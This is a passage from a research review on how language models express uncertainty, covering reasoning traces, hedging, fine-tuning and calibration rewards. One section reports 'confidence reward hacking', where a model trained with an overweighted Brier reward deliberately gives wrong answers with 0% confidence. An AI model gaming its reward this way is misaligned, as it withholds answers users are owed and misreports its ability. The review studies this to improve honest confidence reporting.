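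More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to finished reasoning traces, calibration didn't reliably improve. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

### How a trace can inflate confidence

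Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a less welcome effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They measured how well several signals rank right answers above wrong ones, using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

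| Signal | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought prompt | Reasoning-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate, but the probability of the answer's tokens became useless as a sign of doubt. Welch and colleagues explain that once a trace has concluded that an object is 3 inches long, "3" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the conclusion is right. In their example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in 3 still rose sharply as the trace went on.

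They checked this by masking every mention of the final answer in 3,900 traces from another dataset and recalculating the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, used a similar probability to measure confidence in text-only models. They added "So, the answer is" to each trace, measured the probability of the chosen option, and looked for phrases that predicted it. In one R1 model, "double check" and "make mistake" were associated with lower confidence, but "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, the opposite of what a reader would expect.

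Ozaki and colleagues also argue that such phrases cause overconfidence, but their test is weak. Telling Qwen3 to avoid the phrases most associated with confidence lowered its calibration error from 0.198 to 0.166, but telling it to use them lowered the error almost as much, to 0.167. Telling an R1 Llama model to avoid them cut the error from 0.245 to 0.079 but also cut accuracy from 62% to 25%.

### Why the studies disagree

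Much of the conflict comes from where the researchers measured confidence. Suppose a reasoning model answers the lighthouse question ten times, each time with a fresh trace, and seven of the traces end in 1887. Its intrinsic confidence in 1887 is 0.7. But near the end of any of those seven traces, the reasoning has already arrived at 1887, so the model gives that year a probability close to 1.

All three estimators that Gani and colleagues used measure the model's confidence given the text it has written so far. If the model writes "it was probably 1887" late in its trace, the hedge may look too cautious by these estimates, even if only 70% of complete traces would reach that answer. The results therefore show that hedges poorly match the model's confidence given its earlier steps. They don't show whether hedges match how often complete traces would reach the same answer, which is closer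 to what a user would want to know.

The standard used to judge the confidence also matters. Podolak and Verma, like Yoon and colleagues, judged it by whether the answer was correct. Kirchhof and colleagues compared self-summaries with the model's own answer distribution and found that chain-of-thought mostly didn't help. Both results can hold, because a model may get better at recognising a shaky answer without being able to tell how often it would give each alternative. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right.

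The content of the trace seems to matter more than its length. When the model raises several candidates and rejects some of them, it has something like a small set of samples to summarise, but when it argues for only one answer, it has little besides that argument to draw on. The edited traces in Yoon and colleagues' experiment support this, as does the masking experiment in a different way.

In the reasoning-trained vision model, the "yes" probability ranked answers worse than in the ordinary version on all four datasets, whereas Yoon and colleagues found that self-reports mostly improved. As Welch and colleagues describe it, the follow-up question in the vision study included the image and the answer but not the trace. If stated confidence summarises the trace, that omission could explain the difference, though images and the yes-or-no format may also matter.

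### Reading the hedges from outside

Words of doubt can help indicate whether an answer is reliable even if they don't match a model's confidence step by step. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) divide the number of hedges in a trace by the number of self-checking phrases plus one. A trace with four hedges and one "let me check" scores 2, and a higher score suggests a less reliable answer. They build a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right.

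Across seven models and three multiple-choice datasets, about a quarter of traces contained no hedges, and these led to a correct answer 96% of the time, compared with roughly 80% overall. The ratio alone had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as the models' stated confidence (0.745) and semantic entropy (0.741). Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.790, so the hedges contain information that stated confidence does not. Some of this may reflect question difficulty, since easy questions give a model less reason to hedge.

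This is consistent with what Ozaki and colleagues found about "maybe". A trace that switches between options can be more likely to end in a wrong answer and still lead the model to assign that answer a high probability by the time it writes it.

The method also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the provider shows. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pandey and colleagues could see only summaries of the reasoning. More than half of Claude's summaries had no hedges, and 98% of the answers that went with them were correct. Only seven of Gemini's 775 summaries had no hedges, and three of the seven answers that went with them were marked wrong.

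*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracks the model's uncertainty about each token over a trace, rather than the trace's wording. In correct traces, this uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly. A classifier trained on such features predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.807, whether small models would solve school mathematics problems. Using only the first 300 tokens, it reached 0.801. On logic puzzles, the results for two of the five models were close to chance.

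## Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good reports

Sample and summarise produces fairly accurate reports, but the model has to answer every question ten or twenty times. Fine-tuning could move this repeated sampling into training. Researchers sample a model many times on thousands of questions, write the report that each set of samples justifies, and train the model to produce that report without seeing the samples. If this works, the model can report its uncertainty about new questions in a single pass.

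Researchers have tried three forms of report as training text. If a model answers 1887 seven times, 1878 twice and 1892 once when asked when the invented lighthouse opened, the text could be a self-summary that lists all three years, a hedge such as "It likely opened in 1887", or a percentage such as "1887 (70%)". Self-summaries mostly failed, hedges worked fairly well on short factual questions, and percentages worked only after a change to the training data.

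### Training examples that go out of date

A training example that expresses uncertainty reflects the model's answers when they were sampled. Suppose researchers write the example "It likely opened in 1887", and later training makes the model answer 1878 every time. Training on the example again would teach the model the wrong year and a doubt that its answers no longer show. Yona and colleagues call this the "Bootstrapping Paradox". Base models rarely hedge, so they need examples to learn from, but a fixed set of examples becomes outdated as the model's knowledge changes.

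Fine-tuning a model to report its confidence can also change how long it reasons. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trains reasoning models to predict their confidence partway through a trace. Although it trains them only on the confidence values, their reasoning changes in length even when they aren't asked for their confidence. The paper therefore trains in rounds, each time sampling new traces from the current model, calculating new labels and training on those.

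Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, also recalculate labels during training. In the method they study, a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra material, such as a correct solution. The copy is nearly always certain, and the model learns to sound just as certain without seeing that material. On tasks that involve using software tools, Qwen3 8B stated an average confidence of 0.996 after this training, 32 percentage points above its accuracy. The researchers then sampled several answers from the current model, calculated the share that were correct, and replaced the stated confidence with that share. Average confidence fell to 0.699, within one percentage point of accuracy.

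Recalculating the labels also helped when training moved to another subject. After training on tool use and then on chemistry, the model's calibration error on chemistry was 0.126 with recalculated labels and 0.513 without them. But the labels that weren't recalculated were overconfident from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm labels would do if they started out accurate and became outdated.

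### Training a model to write self-summaries

Kirchhof and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, to write self-summaries. For supervised fine-tuning, they used sample and summarise to produce 10,000 example texts from either Natural Questions or TriviaQA. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each pair had the summary as the preferred text and the greedy answer as the rejected one.

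The table gives SelfReflect scores multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better. "NQ" is Natural Questions, and an epoch is one pass through the 10,000 examples. The first row gives the scores for the model's greedy answers before fine-tuning.

| Training | NQ-trained: training questions | NQ-trained: held-out NQ | NQ-trained: TriviaQA | TriviaQA-trained: training questions | TriviaQA-trained: held-out TriviaQA | TriviaQA-trained: NQ |
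|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| Supervised, 5 epochs | 90 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| Supervised, 10 epochs | 89 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 97 | 94 |
| Supervised, 15 epochs | 88 | 94 | 97 | 92 | 97 | 94 |
| Supervised, 20 epochs | 87 | 93 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 94 |
| DPO, 5 epochs | 95 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| DPO, 20 epochs | 96 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| DPO, 20 epochs, higher learning rate | 99 | 98 | 102 | 102 | 100 | 98 |

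Supervised fine-tuning kept improving the scores on the training questions, but after 20 epochs the held-out scores were about the same as before or worse. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorised individual summaries and didn't learn a general way to describe its answers.

That fits the longer runs, but memorised TriviaQA summaries can't explain why five epochs of training improved scores on Natural Questions by two points, whichever collection the model had trained on. Scores on TriviaQA got one point worse in both cases. Perhaps the model first learned a general habit of mentioning alternatives, which would help on Natural Questions, where answers usually vary more, and hurt on TriviaQA. Two points is a small change, but sample and summarise itself improved the similar-sized Qwen2.5 7B's score on Natural Questions by only five, from the same starting score of 94. Five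 epochs was also the shortest run, so stopping earlier might have worked better.

DPO mostly made the summaries worse, possibly because of the choice of rejected texts. When the model's answers to a question never vary, its greedy answer is already a good summary, and DPO would have trained the model away from it.

Some of the other DPO runs provide little evidence. Two of them set the parameter β to zero, which removes the training signal in the standard formula, and the scores barely changed. The results also contain two entries for five epochs of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO at the lower learning rate, and their scores differ. On the Natural Questions training set, one entry lists 90 and the other 97.

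The paper's abstract says models can't reveal what they are uncertain about, even with explicit fine-tuning. That is a broad claim to base on one model with 8 billion parameters, one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning and two collections of short questions. The appendix is more cautious and leaves the problem to future studies.

The mix of examples may also have been poor. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer every time to 60% of the TriviaQA questions, and if Qwen3 8B is similar, many of its training texts were plain answers with no uncertainty to report. For training on numerical confidence, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing many of the questions that the model always answered the same way, and adding noise to the targets to discourage the model from memorising the 11 possible consistency values.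 The same filtering of questions would be easy to try with self-summaries.

### Training a model to add a hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, set a narrower goal. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), trains a model to answer as before but with a suitable hedge. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and calculated a confidence for every answer from how many of the other nine did not contradict it. They then chose one of nine hedges, based on research into the probabilities that people attach to such phrases. The lighthouse would give these training examples:

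| Sampled answer | Support among the other nine | Hedge | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 6 of 9 (0.67) | Likely | 7 |
| 1878 | 1 of 9 (0.11) | Almost impossible | 2 |
| 1892 | 0 of 9 | Impossible | 1 |

All ten answers go into the training data, so each year appears as often as it did in the samples and only the hedges are new. This should leave the answer distribution unchanged and keep the examples from going out of date during training. One version, FUT-interweave, uses another language model to work the hedge into the sentence, while FUT-postfix adds a short sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer.

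The table shows cMFG scores on PopQA.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt that asks for hedges | FUT-postfix | FUT-interweave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The gains carried over to other question datasets. The interweave version of OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. A different set of hedges worked about as well, with a score of 0.80 on PopQA.

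A model that always sounds half-sure can score about 0.75, so these averages alone don't prove much. The sampled outputs are better evidence. When Eikema and colleagues asked the trained OLMo 2 13B who directed *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" in several samples, but in another it named someone else and called that "almost impossible". At least in this example, the hedge matched the particular answer, not just the difficulty of the question.

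Fine-tuning changed the model's answers little. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues also took 20 answers per question from each version of the model and grouped them by meaning. The distribution of meanings differed between versions only slightly more than it did between two sets of answers from the original model.

The resulting answers read less naturally. The interweave model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. That can be a faithful report of low confidence, but a user could easily think the model was ruling Elsley out, when he was its best guess. The hedges also made 94 of 932 answers less faithful, and the largest drops were in answers where the model was confident but the wording was too unsure.

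### How well hedging transfers

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reports less favourable results for FUT. The researchers used FUT to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on PopQA, then tested them on ten datasets, including science, mathematics and hallucination detection. The average cMFG\* was 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen, compared with 0.67 and 0.63 for MetaFaith prompting without training. According to the paper, FUT works mostly on question answering similar to its training task.

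The individual scores support the weak average more than they support this explanation. Qwen's score rose only from 0.53 to 0.57 on PopQA, the dataset it was trained on, and fell from 0.57 to 0.48 on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. It rose from 0.59 to 0.66 on competition mathematics and from 0.54 to 0.74 on hallucination detection. After FUT, Llama scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on every dataset, with its lowest score on mathematics and one of its highest on PopQA. FUT was therefore only modestly effective in these tests, and it transferred differently in the two models.

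Qwen's drop in average accuracy, from 55% to 38%, is a bigger concern. Llama's stayed at 31%. If Qwen's answers changed that much, many of the hedges in its training data probably no longer matched them by the end of training. FUT's design therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its original answers.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FUT. The researchers used the official code and its recommended hyperparameter search, but they tested the trained models with a prompt that asks for hedges, whereas Eikema and colleagues used a plain one. The researchers also used FUT as the baseline for their own reinforcement learning method.

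### Distilling consistency into a percentage

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage. Before measuring anything, he registered the method, the main hypothesis and the rules for deciding whether to continue. He predicted that training would improve how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers on 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions.

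For each of 2,000 other questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and counted how many were correct. The count set a target of 5% if none were correct, 25% if two were and 95% if all ten were. Each training text paired the model's most common answer with this target. Under the registered plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers.

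| Version | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Registered plan | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| All 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

The registered plan failed, and its rules required stopping. The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence. Of the questions that remained, 963 had ten correct answers out of ten, so the model could fit most of the data by always writing 95%.

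Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory change he had not preregistered. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 he got from the model's uncertainty about its next token. When he assigned the same targets to questions at random, the AUROC was 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

The repaired model used only two confidence levels in practice. It gave 95% confidence to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct, and 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct. These confidence levels are useful for sorting answers but much too extreme. This probably reflects the training data, since the model had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the questions.

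The lost accuracy is harder to explain. Training on wrong answers can't be the main cause, because accuracy fell by almost the same amount under the registered plan, which excluded most of them. But accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The answer format also changed, so the model may just have become better at giving multiple-choice answers.

The targets also measured how often the model was correct, not its intrinsic confidence. Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own answers rather than an outside source of truth, but counting correct answers requires an answer key. If the lighthouse really opened in 1878, the training text would be "1887" with a confidence of 25%, even though the model gives 1887 in seven of ten samples. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can learn to predict its errors, not whether it can report how much its answers vary.

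The answer key also explains the ten-sample signal's AUROC of 0.999, since a count of correct answers predicts correctness. The study reports that the trained model recovered 77.5% of that signal, but the share is about 55% when measured from the chance level of 0.5.

### Why a hedge may be easier to learn than a list

FUT's training covered only nine hedges with roughly 56,000 examples, or about 6,000 per hedge on average. A model can use "likely" in the same way for films, books and birthplaces. A self-summary, however, has to name particular alternatives, and a year or director that appears in one training text may never appear in another. The model can then easily fit the training text by memorising it, which doesn't help with a new question.

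Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn the shortcut of hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without using any information about its own answers. Such a rule could often produce a suitable "possibly", but the model couldn't use it to work out which other years it would have given for the lighthouse. Cacioli raises a similar concern that his repaired model may recognise the kinds of question it usually gets wrong. Success with hedges is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than success with self-summaries would be.

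The postfix version of FUT, which puts the hedge after the answer, scored lower than the interweave version, which often puts the hedge first. This result doesn't support the idea that hedging is easier when the model can react to an answer it has already written. Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges are easier to learn when they fit naturally into the sentence.

Putting the hedge first also means that once the model has written "It is almost impossible that", it has to name an answer it rarely gives. OLMo did this in the *Anything Else* example, and doing so is close to what a self-summary requires. If this behaviour is common, some of the difficulty with self-summaries may come from how Kirchhof and colleagues trained models to write them.

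The scoring also favours hedges. Self-summaries are compared with the greedy answer, which is a strong baseline, while hedges can get a fairly good cMFG score just by avoiding extremes. None of these studies trained one model on both kinds of report from the same samples, so we can't yet attribute the difference in results to the form of the report alone.

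## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning grades responses that the current model has just produced, so it avoids the problem of outdated training examples. The grade can also reflect the size of an error. If the right confidence is 70%, the penalty should be small for stating 65% and large for stating 5%, whereas supervised fine-tuning treats both as the wrong text.

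### Why ordinary rewards leave models overconfident

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a model can attach 99% confidence to every guess without penalty.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering gives a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

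To train a model to state its confidence as a number, researchers use a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best average score to someone who reports the true probability. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward:

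reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting p. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 50% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. The usual reward would average 0.70 in all three cases.

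The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. Doubling the weight of the Brier term creates a similar incentive on hard questions. The best average reward for an answer with probability p of being correct becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

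They call this "confidence reward hacking". The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |

Under such rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some users might prefer that to a guess, but the model also stopped answering questions it could have answered correctly.

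Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves models overconfident, though it doesn't always make them more so. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3 8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers lowered its calibration error from 0.47 to 0.20 and raised its accuracy from 44% to 71%. The error probably fell because the model's confidence was already high and its accuracy moved closer to it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), similar training on mathematics raised the same model's calibration error on general questions from 0.47 to 0.52.

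### Rewards based on correct answers

RLCR rewards factual calibration rather than faithful calibration. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, but only 60% of its answers are correct, it earns the most reward by stating 60% confidence, whereas faithful calibration would require it to state 100%.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to lists of answers. The model reasons once, then gives three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. In one example from a medical dataset, the model lists tuberculosis (0.40), pneumonia (0.30) and bronchitis (0.30), which looks a lot like a self-summary.

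Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to list diagnoses on that dataset, DDXPlus, where several can be correct. They compared its lists with three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The lists contained more correct diagnoses (0.77 per patient against 0.65) and took 510 tokens instead of 1,378, but the top diagnosis was right less often (43% of cases against 55%). Its calibration error was 0.01, about the same as with ordinary RLCR (0.02) and far below the 0.34 of a model trained only for correctness. The training mattered, because prompting the ordinary RLCR model to write a list produced only 0.49 correct diagnoses per patient.

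The results were worse on HotpotQA questions with missing source texts, where only one answer is correct. The three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the list included the right answer less than 30% of the time. The top answer's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model had before training, which the reward failed to correct.

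That habit could be appropriate in a self-summary. If 70% of a model's samples date the invented lighthouse to 1887, 20% to 1878 and 10% to 1892, those percentages describe the samples perfectly and add up to 100%, even if all three years are wrong. Puri and colleagues checked their lists against the correct answers, so their results don't measure how well the lists matched the model's own samples.

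### Rewards based on the model's own consistency

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* does use the model's own samples as the target. The method, RLMF, has seven steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on 1,800 responses to teach it a format in which every sentence has a confidence between 0.00 and 1.00. They calculate the confidences in these examples from 20 further samples per question.
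2. They choose 2,000 PopQA questions. The model answers candidate questions with hedges and rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 responses to each question. A judge model checks each sentence against the sampled responses, and their agreement gives the target confidence. Since the samples come from the current model, the target stays up to date.
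4. Each response earns a weighted sum of rewards. Faithfulness, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated and target confidence, has a weight of 12. Correctness and a Brier reward for factual calibration have a weight of 1 each, and two checks of the format have a weight of 3 each.
5. The researchers subtract the average reward of the 32 responses. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes a response more or less likely.
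6. The model sees its own response and rates from 0 to 1 how sure it is that the stated confidences match its internal confidence. The researchers compare this rating with the share of sentences whose confidence was within 0.10 of the target. If the response was more faithful than average, they multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (rating − share)².
7. After training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, can turn the numbers into words. It receives up to 20 hedges that people associate with roughly the right probability and works suitable ones into the text.

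Suppose the model writes "It opened in 1887" with a confidence of 0.65, and the target is 0.70. The faithfulness reward is 12 × (1 − 0.05²) = 11.97. If the group average is 11.40, this part of the advantage is 0.57. The only sentence is within 0.10 of its target, so the share is 1. A self-rating of 0.8 gives Z = 0.96 and raises the 0.57 to 1.12, while a self-rating of 0.2 gives Z = 0.36 and raises it only to 0.78. If two responses are equally faithful, the one the model judges more accurately gets the larger advantage.

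The table shows cMFG\*, the faithful calibration score, averaged over ten datasets. The middle column shows the score without the scaling in step 6 but with the earlier steps.

| Model | Before training | Without the scaling | Full RLMF | Accuracy before and after RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 31% → 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 55% → 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 57% → 56% |
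| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 49% → 50% |

The untrained models expressed their confidence in words and the trained ones in numbers, so it is fairer to compare them using the trained models' responses after they were rewritten in words. These score 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3 8B, so the rewriting lowers the scores only slightly. Qwen3 8B's starting score is also suspiciously low because of a single result, 0.07 on ARC-Challenge, and averages 0.59 without that dataset.

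### Whether the trained confidences carry information

A score of 0.84 is above the 0.75 that a model can get by always sounding half-sure. But that baseline depends on the model's range of intrinsic confidence, so the average alone doesn't show whether the model did better than it would have by always sounding half-sure.

The researchers say their reliability diagrams for PopQA show that RLMF works about equally well at every level of intrinsic confidence, while the untrained models and those trained with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning do badly when that confidence is low. The paper also gives faithfulness by level for Llama without the scaling in step 6. These are the results for the two extremes.

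| Dataset | Intrinsic confidence of 0 to 0.1 | Intrinsic confidence above 0.9 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SciQ | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

A model that always states the same confidence would average only about 0.55 here, because any change that raised its score at high consistency would lower it at low consistency. Llama's stated confidence must therefore have varied with its consistency, even within a single dataset. This is much stronger evidence than the averages. The reports are still poor when consistency is low. On MMLU, the stated confidence was off by an average of 0.41 when the model almost never repeated its answer.

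The transfer to ten datasets is less impressive because, although the reinforcement learning used only PopQA, the supervised stage before it included 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, some of them held out for validation. The confidences for these questions were calculated from samples. The supervised stage alone raised Llama's score from 0.60 to 0.72, a larger gain than either later addition produced. Without this stage, Qwen3 8B averaged about 0.69 after RLMF instead of 0.83.

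The choice of reinforcement learning dataset mattered less. Training on questions that may have no answer, on hallucination detection or on mathematics word problems gave 0.80 or 0.81 for both 8B models, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to between 41% and 47%. The paper's claim that RLMF preserves accuracy holds for PopQA training but not for these alternatives.

It is also unclear how much the model's self-ratings contribute. The largest reported gain, 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, comes from Qwen3 8B, which scored only 0.51 without the scaling. The two smaller Qwen models scored 0.75 and 0.76 without it, so something probably went wrong in the 8B run. The researchers mention that ordinary reinforcement learning often left models writing gibberish. The scaling raised the other three models' scores by about 0.07.

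The scaling also gives more weight to faithful responses, regardless of how good the self-ratings are. Testing a fixed multiplier would separate the effect of this extra weight from that of the self-ratings. The closest tests suggest that extra weight alone isn't enough. In an early version of the method, raising the weight on faithfulness from 12 to 25 lowered Llama's score on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.57.

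Small changes to the formula can also undo the benefit. When the researchers replaced the squared difference in Z with the absolute difference, Llama's score fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Narrowing the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered the score to 0.74. The researchers used one random seed and reported the best settings they found, so some of these differences may be noise.

### When stated confidence gets stuck on a few values

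Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled three models on mathematics problems before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and that the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

This matters because the size of each update depends on how often the model tries a value. If J is the average reward, uᵢ the average reward for stating confidence value i, and πᵢ the probability of stating it, the gradient for that value's score is

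πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model writes "95%" in 98% of its responses and "40%" in 0.2% of them. Even if "40%" would earn a much higher reward, the gradient for that answer is at most 0.002 times the gap between the best and worst rewards. The model can lower its average error by moving between "90%" and "95%" without learning when to say "40%".

After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics test, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also write that discrimination failed to improve during training, yet the model's final average AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training. Starting with a narrow range of confidence seems to slow the learning but not prevent it.

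The remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. It then uses equal numbers of examples for every target value, since 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

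With this start, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. The four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. RLMF's supervised stage may help for the same reason, since it also shows the model a range of confidences before the rewards begin.

Fan and colleagues avoid sampling the number altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high confidence and L for low. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, software takes the probabilities of these two tokens and calculates

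confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If H has a probability of 0.06 and L has 0.02, the confidence is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. This calculation is differentiable, so training can compute directly how a small change to each parameter would change the confidence and its error. The model no longer has to write "40%" by chance before it can learn that 40% was a better report.

The resulting confidence values are much more varied. On mathematics, CREDO provided 372 usable thresholds for accepting only answers above a certain confidence, compared with 15 to 22 for models trained to write their confidence as a number. Among the most confident half of each model's answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were correct, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's. CREDO's calibration also transferred better, with an error of 0.12 on mathematics after training on code, compared with 0.17 for RLCR.

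Averaging over the digits a model might have written gives part of this benefit without retraining. Fan and colleagues found that, for the model trained only on correctness, averaging raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 but hardly changed the calibration error. CREDO's number isn't part of the model's text, so users see it only if the provider displays it. Like RLCR, CREDO targets correctness rather than consistency.

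### What this changes about the SelfReflect result

The RLMF results contradict the broadest reading of Kirchhof and colleagues' claim that models can't reveal what they are uncertain about. Models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters learned to state, in a single response, a confidence that roughly tracks how consistently they would repeat a sentence. As with trained hedges, the models may do this partly by recognising hard questions, but the report is useful to the reader either way.

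RLMF doesn't show that a model can say what else it might have answered. When the researchers asked the trained Llama model who produced the film *Compliance*, one response named Sophia Lin, another Magnolia Pictures and a third Oscilloscope Laboratories. After rewriting, all three were strongly hedged, but someone who saw only one wouldn't learn the other names. Multi-answer training does produce a list of possible answers, but the confidence given for each is meant to reflect whether it is correct.

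Combining the two looks feasible. In the Brier derivation, z could be 1 whenever a fresh sample from the model gives the listed answer, and p would then be the share of samples that give it. If 70% of the model's samples dated the lighthouse to 1887, 20% to 1878 and 10% to 1892, it would get the highest reward by listing those years with those percentages. The reward would also need to account for how many of the samples the list covers. Otherwise the model could get a perfect Brier score by listing three years it never gives, at 0% each.

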